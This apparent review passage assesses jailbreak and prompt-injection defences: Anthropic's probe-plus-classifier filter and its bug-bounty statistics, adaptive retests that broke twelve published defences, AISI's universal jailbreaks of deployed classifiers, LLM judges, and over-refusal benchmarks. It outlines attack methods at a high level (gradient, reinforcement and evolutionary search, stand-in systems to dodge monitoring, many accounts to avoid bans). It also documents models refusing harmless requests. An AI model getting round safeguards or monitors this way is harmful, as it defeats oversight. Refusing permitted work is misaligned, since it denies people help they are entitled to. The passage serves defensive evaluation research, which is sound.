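The loss at each position is the same binary cross-entropy that the 2025 classifiers used. The temperature $\eta$, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange where the first half scores −4 and the second half scores 4, the harmless first half gets about 0.03% of the weight, so the probe's low scores there add almost nothing to the loss.

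The same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms in harmless exchanges. If 99 of 100 positions correctly score −4 and one wrongly scores 4, the plain average of the losses is about 0.06, while the weighted loss is about 3.9. This suits a live filter, where one confident mistake spoils the whole reply. The 2025 method, which gradually shifted towards the highest score so far, did worse than the weighted loss when the team tried it on the probe.

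Removing either smoothing or weighting roughly triples the attack success rate, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), an outside digest of research papers.

Better labels might reduce the need for the weighting. Alfano and colleagues use a version of this loss but label each request, action or explanation within a conversation separately. In matched comparisons, probes trained on these labels located harmful passages far better than probes trained on one label per conversation. The latter were slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, so the finer labels are mainly useful if the system is meant to resume after a harmless reply.

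### Why the final score combines two classifiers

The team set the probe and an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. The probe did nearly as well as the classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Scientific questions are a small part of general chat, so two filters can refuse equally often there and still differ in how many of a chemist's harmless questions they refuse.

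The probe and the external classifier also tended to miss different attacks. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging helps most when errors differ, and the probe combined with the small external classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system computes

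$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −2, the combined logit is 0.75, a probability of harm of about 68%. If the classifier gives −5 instead, the combined logit is −0.6, or about 35%. A strong score from one can therefore outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other.

The exact weights are not very informative. The team chose the best weighting for each pair using the same attacks it used to report the results, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is. Equal weights worked almost as well, so this bias is probably small.

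Google independently reached a similar design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini models. A very high or very low probe score decides the case, and a language model classifies the uncertain cases in between. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighting counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the result is most relevant to filters that must rarely flag ordinary users' requests.

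In Google's tests, a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change the average. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed under 2%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These figures don't transfer to Anthropic's probes, because Google's simple probes used one layer and lacked the weighted loss. Still, Anthropic's comparisons of probes used conversations cut off at 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the harmless long prompts in Google's test, which averaged more than 900,000.

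Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal activations. Google's evidence is mixed. On published jailbreaks, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model wrote anew for each request, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The Google team also says that its techniques do little against adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the particular defence.

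### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with its two predecessors and with their own implementation of the older design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, under the 2025 rubric grading. The computing figures are relative to the older filter.

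| System | Filter's computing | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with linear probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Most of the improvement for users came from the exchange classifier. Splitting the work into two stages cut computing by four-fifths and left jailbreak resistance and refusals about the same. Adding the probe cut computing by another factor of eight but raised refusals by 39%, which is 140 more a day on a service with a million daily queries. The probe's extra flags on scientific requests may partly explain the increase, since the probe now has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision.

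The reduction in computing is the least disputable result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filter on the model it protected.

The final system let through fewer serious attacks than the two-stage system but also refused more. The team could presumably have raised the final system's threshold to bring refusals down to 0.036% of traffic, but it didn't publish a vulnerability rate at that setting. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from a better filter and how much from a stricter threshold.

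### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found the final system's single high-risk vulnerability. They had found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the final system were no better than that, the expected number of discoveries in 198,000 attempts would be

$$\lambda = 198{,}000 \times \frac{13}{695{,}000} \approx 3.7$$

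When rare events happen independently at a constant rate, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing one or none is

$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) = e^{-3.7} \times 4.7 \approx 0.12$$

So a filter no better than the older design would do this well about 12% of the time. The older design's rate is itself an estimate, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%. The result favours the final system, but 15% is above the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. The evidence that the final system improves on the two-stage system is much weaker. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none would occur 48% of the time.

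The attempts are also not independent. One person may send hundreds of variations of an idea, and a method that works once may soon produce several reports. Suppose, for illustration, that five people had found all 13 vulnerabilities in the older design. The expected number of successful people in the smaller test would then be about 1.4, with a 58% chance of one or none. Such clustering raises the chance of a lucky result above the 12% estimate.

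The test also changed. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for attacks that worked on many questions. Better information and higher pay should make serious vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in the final system's favour. The new questions could have raised or lowered the rate. The final system also guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose own training affects how well the whole product resists attack.

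The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions, so Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak. The high-risk attack must have got answers to six or seven. Seven of eight would pass the 75% threshold that FAR.AI uses in its leaderboard, so the attack may count as universal by FAR.AI's definition.

Measuring success per attempt can also understate the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks from an automated attacker against their probe. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell about fifteenfold, from 8.27% to 0.56%. The number of harmful tasks with at least one working attack fell only about fivefold, from 77 to 16 out of 88. The automated attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so a real attacker might do better.

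### What the 0.05% measures

The refusal rate is much more precise, because it comes from ordinary traffic instead of a handful of discoveries. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which means it recorded what the filter would have blocked in live traffic without blocking anything. The filter flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

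In its public summary, Anthropic calls this flag rate the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but measuring that refusal rate would require sorting the flagged queries into harmful and harmless ones.

The flag rate doesn't measure how refusals affect users. Someone whose question is blocked may rephrase it, give up on a project or move to a competitor, and none of that happens in a shadow test. The rate is also per query, and regular users send many queries. If flags were spread evenly across queries, a person who sent 100 would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, people in some professions probably see far more refusals than others, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report production refusal rates by profession.

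In a partial comparison from a different field, Alfano and colleagues found that their probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions when set to flag 5% of harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult validation set. General-purpose language models used as classifiers flagged 0% to 0.09%, but they evaluated whole sessions, while the probe evaluated every token. Alfano and colleagues note that zero flags in 3,217 sessions is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.12%. Anthropic's vulnerability rates would have been easier to interpret with similar uncertainty ranges.

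The most quoted improvement in refusals is the least reliable, because it compares figures that were measured differently. Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* repeats both figures. The 0.38% was a rise in refused conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries flagged on a different model a year later, by filters with different thresholds. Anthropic's comparison with its own reimplementation of the older design shows a drop of just under a third.

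Even that comparison isn't entirely like for like. The published comparison uses refusal rates from each system's first week on production traffic, while the description of the final system cites the month-long shadow deployment. Some of the gap could come from differences in what people asked.

### Attackers outside the bounty

The bounty also missed some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme broke the two-stage system, even though its vulnerability rate in the bounty was less than half that of the older design. The table doesn't include these breaks because it counts only what bounty participants found.

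Part of the difference may come from the testers' access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests of earlier Constitutional Classifiers by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers had models with and without safeguards, internal documents about the defences, and the classifiers' scores on each attempt. They found universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. An ordinary criminal wouldn't have that information. The scores are especially valuable because an attacker can use them to see whether a failed idea came close.

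Some of the jailbreaks Anthropic studied also made the model less accurate, which makes those jailbreaks less useful to an attacker. The loss of accuracy varied widely, so Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Automation is also reducing the time needed to find jailbreaks. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attacker with bounty participants on three later generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. Over eight questions and three classifiers, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases. It took one or two days of work, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts comes from 1,736 hours of work by hand, and an attacker with such a system could make far more attempts in that time.

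## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers (2025)

Most developers of published defences have used an easier test than Anthropic, which paid people to attack its filters and let them change tactics as they learned what the filters blocked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences with attacks tuned to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but in the retest they rose above 90% for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nearly all the defences were other people's work.

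### Replaying attacks and adapting them

In a static evaluation, testers replay a fixed list of attacks and count how many succeed. This takes few resources, and other teams can repeat it exactly. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker watches how the defence responds, changes the attack and tries again.

Spotlighting, one of the twelve, marks text from outside sources so that a model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) tested the defence on 1,000 generated documents containing attacks, all variations on one simple idea.

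People who rely on a defence need to know how it does against the best attack somebody could bring. Let $A$ be all the attacks that someone could find and afford, and $S$ the smaller set that the testers tried. Then

$$\max_{a \in S} \text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Trying more attacks can raise the highest measured rate but never lower it. Unless the graders count failures as successes, the best result from a fixed list can only make a defence look as strong as it is, or stronger.

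Fixed and adaptive attacks can give very different results, because fixed attack lists consist mostly of prompts that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues ran one standard fixed attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never succeeded, so a filter that blocked nothing would have scored perfectly on that test. Their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the same unprotected model.

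Designers also use known attacks to build their defences. RPO, for instance, is a safety instruction that developers add to the prompt. Its designers used an optimiser to find wording that stopped a set of earlier attacks. Good results on similar attacks are therefore weak evidence that such a defence will stop new ones.

An adaptive attacker usually also gets more attempts, which makes it hard to tell how much adapting contributes. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, kept the scenarios, models and scoring the same and measured success rates of 0–1% on an attacker's opening move and 8.3–19.0% after 15 rounds. But an attack with a 1% chance per independent try would succeed about 14% of the time in 15 tries, so repetition alone could explain much of that rise. Nasr and colleagues' comparison is ambiguous for the same reason, since it compares one fixed attack with a search of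 up to 800 queries. A real attacker can both adapt and repeat, so the higher figures are still the relevant ones.

### What the attackers knew and spent

Nasr and colleagues retested the defences with three automated attack methods and a public competition. Gradient search uses a model's internal calculations to choose changes to a prompt, reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own results, and evolutionary search keeps promising attacks and varies them.

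| Attacker | What it could see | Budget | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (RPO only) | The model's weights and internal calculations | 500 steps of 512 queries in the standard version | Design of the attack |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs, a score for each attempt, and the methods section of the defence's paper | 32 sessions of five attempts per case | Design of the attack |
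| Evolutionary search | Outputs, plus a filter's confidence score and verdict | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Design of the attack |
| Competition | The AI's reasoning and actions, and whether the attack worked | More than 500 people, $20,000 in prizes | People wrote the attacks |

Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only an answer or a refusal, not the model's weights or confidence scores. The team deliberately gave its automated attackers more information, following the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. It also allowed them plenty of computing power, because it wanted to find out whether anyone could break a defence. It left the question of how much computing an attack needs to later work.

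Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker a lot. MELON is a defence that looks for signs of an attack by running an AI agent twice. On Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against it 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code.

Setting the attacker's budget too low can mislead testers in the same way as a fixed list. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers usually test defences against harmful retraining with a fixed amount of training, but an attacker who has the weights can keep training.

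### The results

Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are jailbreak defences. The other ten address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. The rates marked "rerun" come from a fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other figures in that column come from earlier tests.

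| Type | Defence | Aimed at | Fixed or weaker attacks | Adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | 28% (rerun) | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 21% (rerun) | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Injection | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 2% | 96% |
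| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 15% (rerun) | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 26% (rerun) | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 0% (rerun) | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 28% (rerun) | 90% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | 0% | 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 0.24% | 89% |

The earlier figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel appear only in the study's chart, which the software developer Willison (2025) describes in *New prompt injection papers*. The chart shows 0% for Model Armor under the fixed attack, while the study's results table shows 28%. The rows do not rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's original test where it could, and those tests define success differently.

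The fixed attack worked 30% of the time on Gemini with no defence, so Spotlighting and PromptGuard had hardly reduced its success rate even before attackers adapted. RPO and Circuit Breakers are more relevant to jailbreaks. RPO steers the model through its prompt, while Circuit Breakers retrains the model to break off when it starts producing harmful content. Both had done well against weaker attempts to get harmful requests answered, but both failed almost completely in the retest. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary use only for the agent defences, so their results don't show whether RPO or Circuit Breakers made models less helpful.

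### The four filters

The filters read text that an agent has fetched and block it if it looks like an attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that their developers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Model Armor is a commercial Google product whose design is not public. For all four, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success and the effect on legitimate work with the same underlying models. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

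| Filter | Harmless tasks completed, out of 97 | Attack success rate | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 70 | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 57 | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 38 | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 38 | 71% | 46 |

Any loss of helpfulness from PromptGuard is too small to distinguish from noise. The GPT-5 Mini agent completed five more tasks with PromptGuard than without it. But PromptGuard stopped very few attacks. PIGuard stopped the most, but an agent using it completed only about half as many tasks as an unprotected one. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate.

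A filter can also block a lot of legitimate work and still be easy to get past. Protect AI stopped the agent from completing the same 34 tasks as PIGuard did, yet attackers got past it 90% of the time. The team left out some attack goals for Protect AI because the filter wrongly flagged the information the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so its attack rate isn't exactly comparable with PIGuard's.

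*MELON* (2025) reports a separate test of a detector built on DeBERTa, the small language model that also underlies Protect AI's filter. With GPT-4o as the agent, the detector raised false alarms on 61.86% of the same 97 tasks, and the share the agent completed fell from 80% to 38%.

PIGuard's poor result for users is surprising, because its designers built it to avoid false alarms. *InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the filter under an earlier name, tested it on harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The paper reported that the filter handled these sentences, other harmless text and known attacks better than rival filters did. But the filter blocked much of the harmless text in the later agent tasks, which was different from the text in the earlier tests. A fixed test set can therefore make a filter look more helpful than it is, as well as more robust.

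Many of the successful attacks were also hard to detect because they read like ordinary office instructions. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could catch them only by raising many more false alarms. Weapons content is easier to detect in one respect, because it usually has a recognisable subject. The results for these four filters therefore don't carry over directly to jailbreak filters such as Anthropic's, but they do show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a filter works.

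The team also got past several guardrails used together. It still thinks filters are worth having because they stop careless or unskilled attackers.

### When an attack fails

A failed adaptive attack shows only that a particular attacker failed with a particular budget. The evolutionary search and the human competition had 29 combinations of defence, model and task in common. The search broke 20 of these (69%), and people broke all 29. If the team had used only the automated search, the other nine would have looked secure.

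No single person did nearly as well as the crowd. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The crowd reached 100% by pooling the attempts of many people with different ideas, and a popular product faces the same kind of varied attack. Jain and colleagues saw a similar effect when they combined three attacking models, which together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

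A mathematical guarantee can have the same weakness if it assumes something about the attacks. MELON's authors proved a bound for a version that combines $n$ separate checks, each of which compares the agent's behaviour in a normal run with its behaviour when a neutral task replaces the user's request. A high similarity between the two runs suggests that hidden instructions are in control. The chance of missing an attack satisfies

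$$P(\text{miss}) \le e^{-2n(\mu_V - \theta)^2}$$

Here $\mu_V$ is the average similarity during an attack and $\theta$ is the alarm threshold. With 100 checks, an average of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%.

The formula holds only if the checks make independent mistakes and $\mu_V$ stays above $\theta$. But the attacker influences $\mu_V$, and if they find attacks that bring it below $\theta$, the guarantee no longer applies and extra checks make a miss more likely.

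The MELON paper reported an average success rate of 1.27% across four fixed attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the informed search later reached 95% against the two-run version. Differences in set-up may explain some of that gap. One kind of fixed attack succeeded in 0.79% of the original cases on that model, but a similar one succeeded in 23% of cases in the retest.

### Production filters

Developers of large chat services can reply, with some justification, that their own filters are much better than these. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the language models Anthropic builds its classifiers from, and the evolutionary search had access to the filters' confidence scores.

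Model Armor, one of the twelve defences, is a commercial product, so the set is not purely academic. Companies also try ideas from the published literature. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's team tested a variant of Spotlighting and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the attack text as the model reads it, a narrower effect than teaching the model whom to obey.

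Two later studies provide more direct evidence about layered and deployed jailbreak filters. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) describes a pipeline of openly available models that cut the success rate of standard attacks to 0% on clearly dangerous requests, but an attack aimed at its separate layers succeeded on 71% of them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated attacker produced universal jailbreaks against two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

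FAR.AI's pipeline failed even though the team had set its filters strictly enough to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries, a rate it calls impractically high for most uses. The objection about confidence scores doesn't apply to the UK result, because the institute's attacker saw only whether the classifier had blocked a request. Using larger, better filters and giving the attacker less information were therefore not enough to prevent a break.

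### The value of making attacks expensive

A defence that attackers can eventually break may still stop most of them. Against PIGuard, the evolutionary search needed a median of 46 queries when it succeeded. The institute needed about 660,000 queries for Anthropic's system and 800,000 for OpenAI's. These figures aren't directly comparable because the institute wanted a universal jailbreak, but the production filters clearly took far more effort to break. Davies's team had also seen the time needed to break some models rise from minutes to hours.

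The institute said those queries cost only about $330 and $210, but these figures leave out labour, which was most of the expense. Its researchers spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with smaller budgets, and the result doesn't show that such people could do the same.

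The institute also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company closed each account after 100 flagged requests, and the classifier flagged half of an attacker's 660,000 requests, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. The institute recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges each exchange separately cannot detect that someone is testing it hundreds of thousands of times. Both companies have since added measures against this particular attack.

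Making attacks take more effort protects against some harms better than others. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is persuasive for an agent with access to private email, where one successful attack can be enough, but less so for weapons, where an amateur who needs dozens of answers may give up if each one is slow to get. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection, because one skilled person can do the work of developing it and everyone who receives it can then use it with little effort until the model's developer notices.

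Monitoring can also miss an attack that was developed on another system. McKenzie and colleagues developed a version of their attack on their own stand-in system, using only 15 hours of processor time on one advanced AI chip. It then succeeded on 33% of dangerous requests to the target pipeline with at most 40 attempts per request, which leaves little traffic for a monitor to detect. The researchers add that this version would not work against filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's do.

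## How graders score harmful answers and needless refusals

Attack success rates and refusal rates depend on a grader to decide which answers are harmful and which are refusals. Testers usually have too many answers for people to read, so they use another language model, called a judge, as the grader. Judges agree with each other much more about refusals than about harm.

### Two judges reading the same answers

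Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download, using four sets of English prompts. OR-Bench has 81,014 prompts, nearly all harmless but worded to look harmful. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. ToxiGen has about 251,000 statements about demographic groups, roughly half of them toxic, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless openings from Wikipedia. The models produced more than seven million answers. Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one.

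Much of the harmful content in these sets is offensive text, and nobody tuned the prompts to get past a particular defence, so the scores don't measure how well weapons filters resist jailbreaks. But anyone testing such filters faces the same grading problem.

These are some of the results on OR-Bench, as the Llama judge graded them:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
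|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, which is practically zero. (The harmful column rests on only 655 prompts, so Llama-3-8B's 0.3% is about two answers.)

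Comparing Qwen with Airavata doesn't show that a model can refuse more harmful requests without becoming less helpful. Qwen may simply be better trained, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when one developer makes one filter stricter. When the team that built OR-Bench tested 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, as Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues note in *BioTIER* (2026).

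The two judges gave almost the same scores for over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990. One put Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless ToxiGen prompts at 8.61% and the other at 8.71%. Their scores for harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. The Llama judge rated the same model's answers unsafe for 0.11% of toxic prompts, and the Qwen judge for 1.12%. ToxiGen has about 125,700 toxic prompts, so these rates correspond to roughly 140 and 1,400 unsafe answers.

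The two judges disagreed about which models were worse, not only about how bad they all were. If one judge had just been ten times as strict as the other about every model, their scores would still have been perfectly correlated, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the correlation. Most of the disputed answers helped indirectly, or gave some help along with a disclaimer or warning, and the judges had different thresholds for counting such answers as harmful.

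Al Hasan and Biswas tried to check the judges against a person. One of them read 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those numbers can't both be right, because a person can agree with at most one of two judges who label an answer differently, so the matches can't total more than 50. The study also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, so there should have been no disagreements to read. The check therefore gives no good reason to prefer either judge, and both judges were also among the models being graded.

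This affects any chart with over-refusal on one axis and harmful answers on the other. A model's position on the refusal axis hardly depends on the judge, but its position on the harm axis can change tenfold. Under the Llama judge, Llama-3.1-8B over-refused less than Rakuten-7B on ToxiGen and also had a lower rate of harmful compliance, 0.11% against 0.57%. If a reader took Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from the Qwen judge and Rakuten-7B's from the Llama judge, the Llama model would look twice as harmful. This mistake is easy to make when comparing defences from two papers that used different judges.

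The same thing can happen to the curve for a single filter tested at several thresholds. If a stricter threshold stops the blatant answers first, a larger share of the answers that get through will be partial ones, which judges dispute. Changing the judge could then alter the curve's shape as well as its height.

### The jailbreak tax

An answer can also look harmful but be wrong. It takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside testers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model whose answers they could compare. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers.

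They used 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse one subject, either by instructing them to or by retraining them. After retraining, the 70-billion-parameter version refused 95.5% of the maths problems. They then ran eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded the maths problems to mention harmful subjects without changing the arithmetic. Because odd wording could itself make a problem harder, they also wrote versions about equally odd but harmless subjects, such as magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form.

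Let $B$ be the share of questions that the unrestricted model gets right, and $U$ the share it gets right among those where the jailbreak produced an answer. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B - U}{B}$$

The calculation of $U$ leaves out refusals, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works.

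The unrestricted 70-billion-parameter Llama got 93.9% of the school problems right. Under one automated attack that needed only the model's replies, about 8% of the answers obtained were correct, a relative drop of 91%. Counting non-refusals would score all of these answers as successes, including the wrong ones. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

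Other attacks barely reduced accuracy. Changing the developer's instructions to the model produced answers as good as the original ones, and retraining the model also preserved most of its accuracy. The models could therefore still answer the questions they refused, and the losses came from the attacks. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy. Larger models didn't reliably lose less accuracy, and harder problems didn't consistently increase the loss.

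Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose a model normally gets 94% of questions right. An attack that gets answers to 90 out of 100 questions with a 91% tax yields about 8 correct answers, while an attack that gets only 20 answers but has no tax yields about 19.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured the same effect on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack, and 49% under another. If every question is counted as answered, the formula above gives taxes of about 56% and 34%.

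These losses look smaller than they are because each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. The first attack removed about 85% of Claude's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 51%.

Even large accuracy losses from jailbreaks give developers limited protection, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. The smallest loss therefore matters much more than the average, and two attacks on the same model already differ by 17 percentage points in accuracy. These losses also protect less against experts than amateurs, since an expert may notice the mistakes and ask again.

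These results don't show how much accuracy a jailbroken model loses when it gives weapons instructions. The loss could be greater for a long procedure than for a multiple-choice test, because one wrong step can ruin all the others, but these experiments don't test that. Anthropic's rubric grading is better than counting non-refusals, but it doesn't measure accuracy either.

### What the usual helpfulness tests measure

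Developers use several kinds of test to show that a safeguard hasn't made a model less helpful:

| Test | What it contains | What testers usually count |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 hand-written harmless prompts that look harmful | Refusals |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, rewritten by a language model | Refusals |
| WildChat | Real conversations with a chatbot | Refusals or flags |
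| MMLU | School and university exam questions | Correct answers |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Correct answers |

XSTest was designed to catch models that react to alarming words. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a case in which Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, a routine way to stop a program. Recent models rarely make this mistake. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, tested in August 2026, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A good XSTest score therefore no longer distinguishes one model from another.

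The same models still refused some prompts in harder test sets. They refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of 1,187 harmless prompts that people had checked.

These figures cover only refusals that the model itself wrote. Of the hard OR-Bench prompts, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% itself, and Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4%. A user would have been refused on 23.6% of the prompts, and a tester who read only the model's own text would miss nearly three-quarters of those refusals.

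Testers can also miscount refusals if they search for stock phrases instead of using a judge. Jordan found that phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all prompts, including harmful ones, while two judges together put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Phrase matching undercounted refusals by Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because the model declined in a more conversational style.

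Papers on new defences usually report scores on tests like these. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its filter wrongly blocked 2.2% of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 1.6% of OR-Bench. These figures are useful for a general chatbot, but neither shows how the filter would handle requests from a particular profession.

### A question about a measles vaccine

Suppose a vaccine researcher asks, "Does the weakened virus in the measles vaccine survive a night at room temperature?" The question is harmless, and the answer could keep a clinic from giving children a useless dose. A filter that blocks every question about live viruses would block this one.

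If one ordinary chat in 5,000 mentions a live virus, the filter's refusal rate on a sample like WildChat is 0.02%. If ten of every 10,000 questions on an accuracy test mention one, the score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it doesn't fall at all if the developer tests the model without its filter. The problem won't show up on XSTest unless one of its 250 prompts happens to be about a live virus. The developer can therefore truthfully report excellent results on all of these tests even though the researcher can hardly use the product.

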